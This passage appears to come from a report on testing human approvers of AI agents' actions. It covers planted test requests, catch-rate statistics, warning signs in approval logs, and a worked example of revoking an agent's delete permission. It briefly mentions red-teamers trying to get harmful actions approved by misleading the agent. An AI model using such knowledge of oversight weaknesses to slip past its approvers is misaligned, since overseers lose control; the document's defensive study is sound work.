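Approvers may learn to spot the tests. Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 completed cases as tests, from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a part of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. The laboratory now gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test, fines them a dollar for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to improve later tests. A company can copy this by letting approvers mark a request as a suspected test when they answer. It should leave recognised tests out of the catch rate. If approvers caught 24 of 30 test requests but recognised five of those 24 as tests, the catch rate is 19 out of 25, or 76%.

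Announcing each test would avoid deceiving anyone, but people would probably perform better than they do in normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

Secret tests can also damage trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors in agents' output but acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. It also warns that a measure can stop working once people aim for it, which is another reason not to pay approvers for refusals. A company should tell approvers that tests will happen, but not when, and respond to a missed seed with a break,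 a change of duties or retraining, as the paper suggests. The company should also warn the engineer whose name appears on a seed, because a careful approver may phone to ask about the request.

The most serious objection to seeds is that they test only for failures their author thought of. Reid and colleagues suggest drawing some cases from past activity. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and the company then checks whether approvers reach it under a normal workload. This can reveal failures that no author thought of, but not those that the reviewers also miss. A company can also hire outsiders to try to get a harmful-looking action approved by any route, including by misleading the agent. Buser and colleagues make a similar case for keeping covert tests in baggage screening, partly because screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a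 bag without a projected image is safe.

### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose approvers catch 24 of 30 seeds, or 80%. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, because another 30 seeds would give a somewhat different result. A standard 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

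where *p̂* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. With *p̂* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from 63% to 90%. It assumes that each seed is a separate test. Thirty versions of the same fault would say a lot about that fault and almost nothing about any other.

A perfect score also leaves a lot of doubt. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* seeds is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

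$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 seeds this is 9.5%, so approvers who caught every seed might still miss about one bad request in ten. The table also shows how long each test would take at the online shop, where approvers handle 11 requests each working day, if 5% of those requests were seeds, which is the Houston laboratory's target.

| Seeds, all caught | Miss rate could still be | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
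| 30 | 9.5% | 11 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 21 weeks |
| 149 | 2% | 54 weeks |
| 299 | 1% | 109 weeks |

Scoring individuals takes even longer. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners required about 100 projections each, and that scores with consequences for the screeners required an average of 214. At the shop, each request goes to two of five administrators, so each administrator would take nearly two years to see 100 seeds. Short lists help approvers read carefully, but they also make individual scores too unreliable to use for pay or discipline.

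An AI reviewer can answer 299 seeds in an afternoon. The company has to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

### What the second approver adds

Recording both answers lets the company see which seeds only the second approver caught. Suppose each of the 30 seeds went to a database expert and an approver from another team:

| | Outside approver refused | Outside approver approved | Total |
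|---|---|---|---|
| Expert refused | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Expert approved | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 30 |

The expert caught 70% of the seeds and the pair caught 80%, so the outside approver added three catches, or ten percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 26 points). This gain is much smaller than the outside approver's own catch rate of 63% because the expert also refused most of the seeds that approver caught.

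If the two approvers' misses had been independent, the outside approver would have caught about six (63%) of the nine seeds that the expert missed, but caught only three. Nine seeds are too few to prove that the approvers tend to miss the same problems, but the company should read the six that both missed and look for a common fault.

### Warning signs in the log

Seeds give results slowly, so a company also needs signs it can check every week. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long reviewers spend on each request. They also recommend setting a maximum workload in advance. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

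| Sign | Worrying pattern | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of requests approved | Rises while the requests stay similar | Careful and careless approvers can have almost the same rate |
| Reading time against the request's length | Long requests take no longer than short ones | An open page may go unread, and an expert may need only one field |
| Disagreement: share of requests on which approvers differ | Almost none over several hundred requests | Two approvers may disagree often and still miss the same faults |
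| Refusals per approver, for similar requests | One person refuses far less than colleagues | Some refusals may be for show |
| Edits requested: share of requests sent back for changes | Falls to almost nothing | Trivial edits can make an approver look careful |
| Emergency overrides, as a share of consequential actions | Rises, or one person accounts for most | There may be none because normal approval is too easy |

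Disagreement is especially useful because even careful people sometimes differ. If two approvers each wrongly refuse 2% of sound requests, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 4% of them. The chance that they agree on 100 sound requests in a row is only about 2%. A long run of agreement therefore suggests that one approver is copying the other or that neither is reading. When the Houston laboratory hid the first firearms examiner's conclusions from the second, the two initially disagreed in 8 of 40 cases.

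Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can justify running a seeded test sooner, but they cannot replace one, because none shows whether a particular approval was right.

### Following the procedure and catching errors

Hospitals have tried to make nurses follow double-checking rules more often. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found only four studies of such efforts:

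| Setting | Main changes | What the study measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation units, United States | Signature stickers, posters, training | Recorded double-checks of insulin | 35% | 72% |
| Children's hospital, United States | Weekly feedback, reminders, a check built into the routine | Two-person checks of infusion pump settings | 0% | 90% |
| Newborn intensive care, Malaysia | Training, posters, written procedures | Dose calculations checked by a second nurse | 79.3% | 4.7% |
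| Large hospital, China | Mandatory checks, barcodes, audits | Compliance in inspections and records | Not given | 100% |

The pump project is the most encouraging because staff found and corrected four wrong settings before patients received the medicine. But the review doesn't report how many errors both checkers missed, so the project's catch rate is unknown. The other three results show whether nurses performed or recorded checks, not how many errors they caught. The sticker project may have improved the paperwork more than the checking. So none of the four shows that following the rule more often raised the catch rate.

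The Malaysian result is a reason not to rely on training. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to nurses having trouble finding a second nurse and being reluctant to interrupt busy colleagues. If approvers skip checks, a company should first find out whether they have time to do them.

### What to do when a test fails

The right response depends on what the missed seeds have in common.

| Pattern in the missed seeds | Response to try first |
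|---|---|
| Approvers missed them at busy times or late in a session | Shorten the list of actions that need approval |
| Approvers who know the system caught them, but others didn't | Change the approvers or train them |
| Everyone missed a fault that software can detect | Automate the check |
| Everyone missed a fault that software cannot detect | Add a delay or a reliable undo |
| No remedy works and one bad action could ruin the company | Withdraw the agent's permission |

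Better tools can help approvers catch faults they are able to recognise. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists reviewing automatically generated radiotherapy plans detected 25% of one type of planted dose error without a checklist and 75% with it. Another type of error took more experience to detect. The checklist raised its detection rate from 50% to 100% among physicists, but only from 0% to 17% among trainees. The two groups took part in separate studies, but the difference suggests that a checklist cannot replace an experienced approver.

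Participants in Court and colleagues' test afterwards ranked safe default margins first among possible remedies, followed by an alert when someone changes a default, then checklists and automated verification, and finally training and user guides. This ranking reflects their judgement, since nobody had tested the remedies against one another. It makes sense because a safe default can prevent the error even when people haven't read the warning in the manual.

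Suppose the online shop's 30 seeds contained four types of fault:

| Planted fault | Seeds | Caught by at least one approver |
|---|---|---|
| The command would reach the production database instead of the test copy | 8 | 8 |
| A payment has the wrong amount or recipient | 8 | 8 |
| Customer data would go to the wrong company | 6 | 6 |
| The backup copy is on the server that the action would delete | 8 | 2 |

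The shop handles about 2,750 requests a year. If 1 in 100 is bad and the faults occur in the same proportions as in the seeds, a 90% catch rate would let through about 3 bad requests a year, and a 63% catch rate about 10. Either is too many when a single request can destroy a database, so the shop can act without waiting for a larger test.

In all six seeds that both approvers missed, the backup was on the server to be deleted. The form gave the backup's location, but neither approver compared it with the server in the command. A third approver from the same team would probably help little, while software can compare the two locations every time. The shop therefore makes a different server the default location for backups and has the harness refuse any deletion that would also destroy the backup. The shop also revokes the agent's permission to delete servers until that check works.

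The shop keeps both approvers because the outside approver was the only one to catch three of the seeds involving customer data. Together they caught all 22 seeds of the other three types, although their miss rate for those could still be almost 13%. The next test uses new seeds, including some where the backup is on a different virtual server but the same physical machine, a fault that the new check would not detect.
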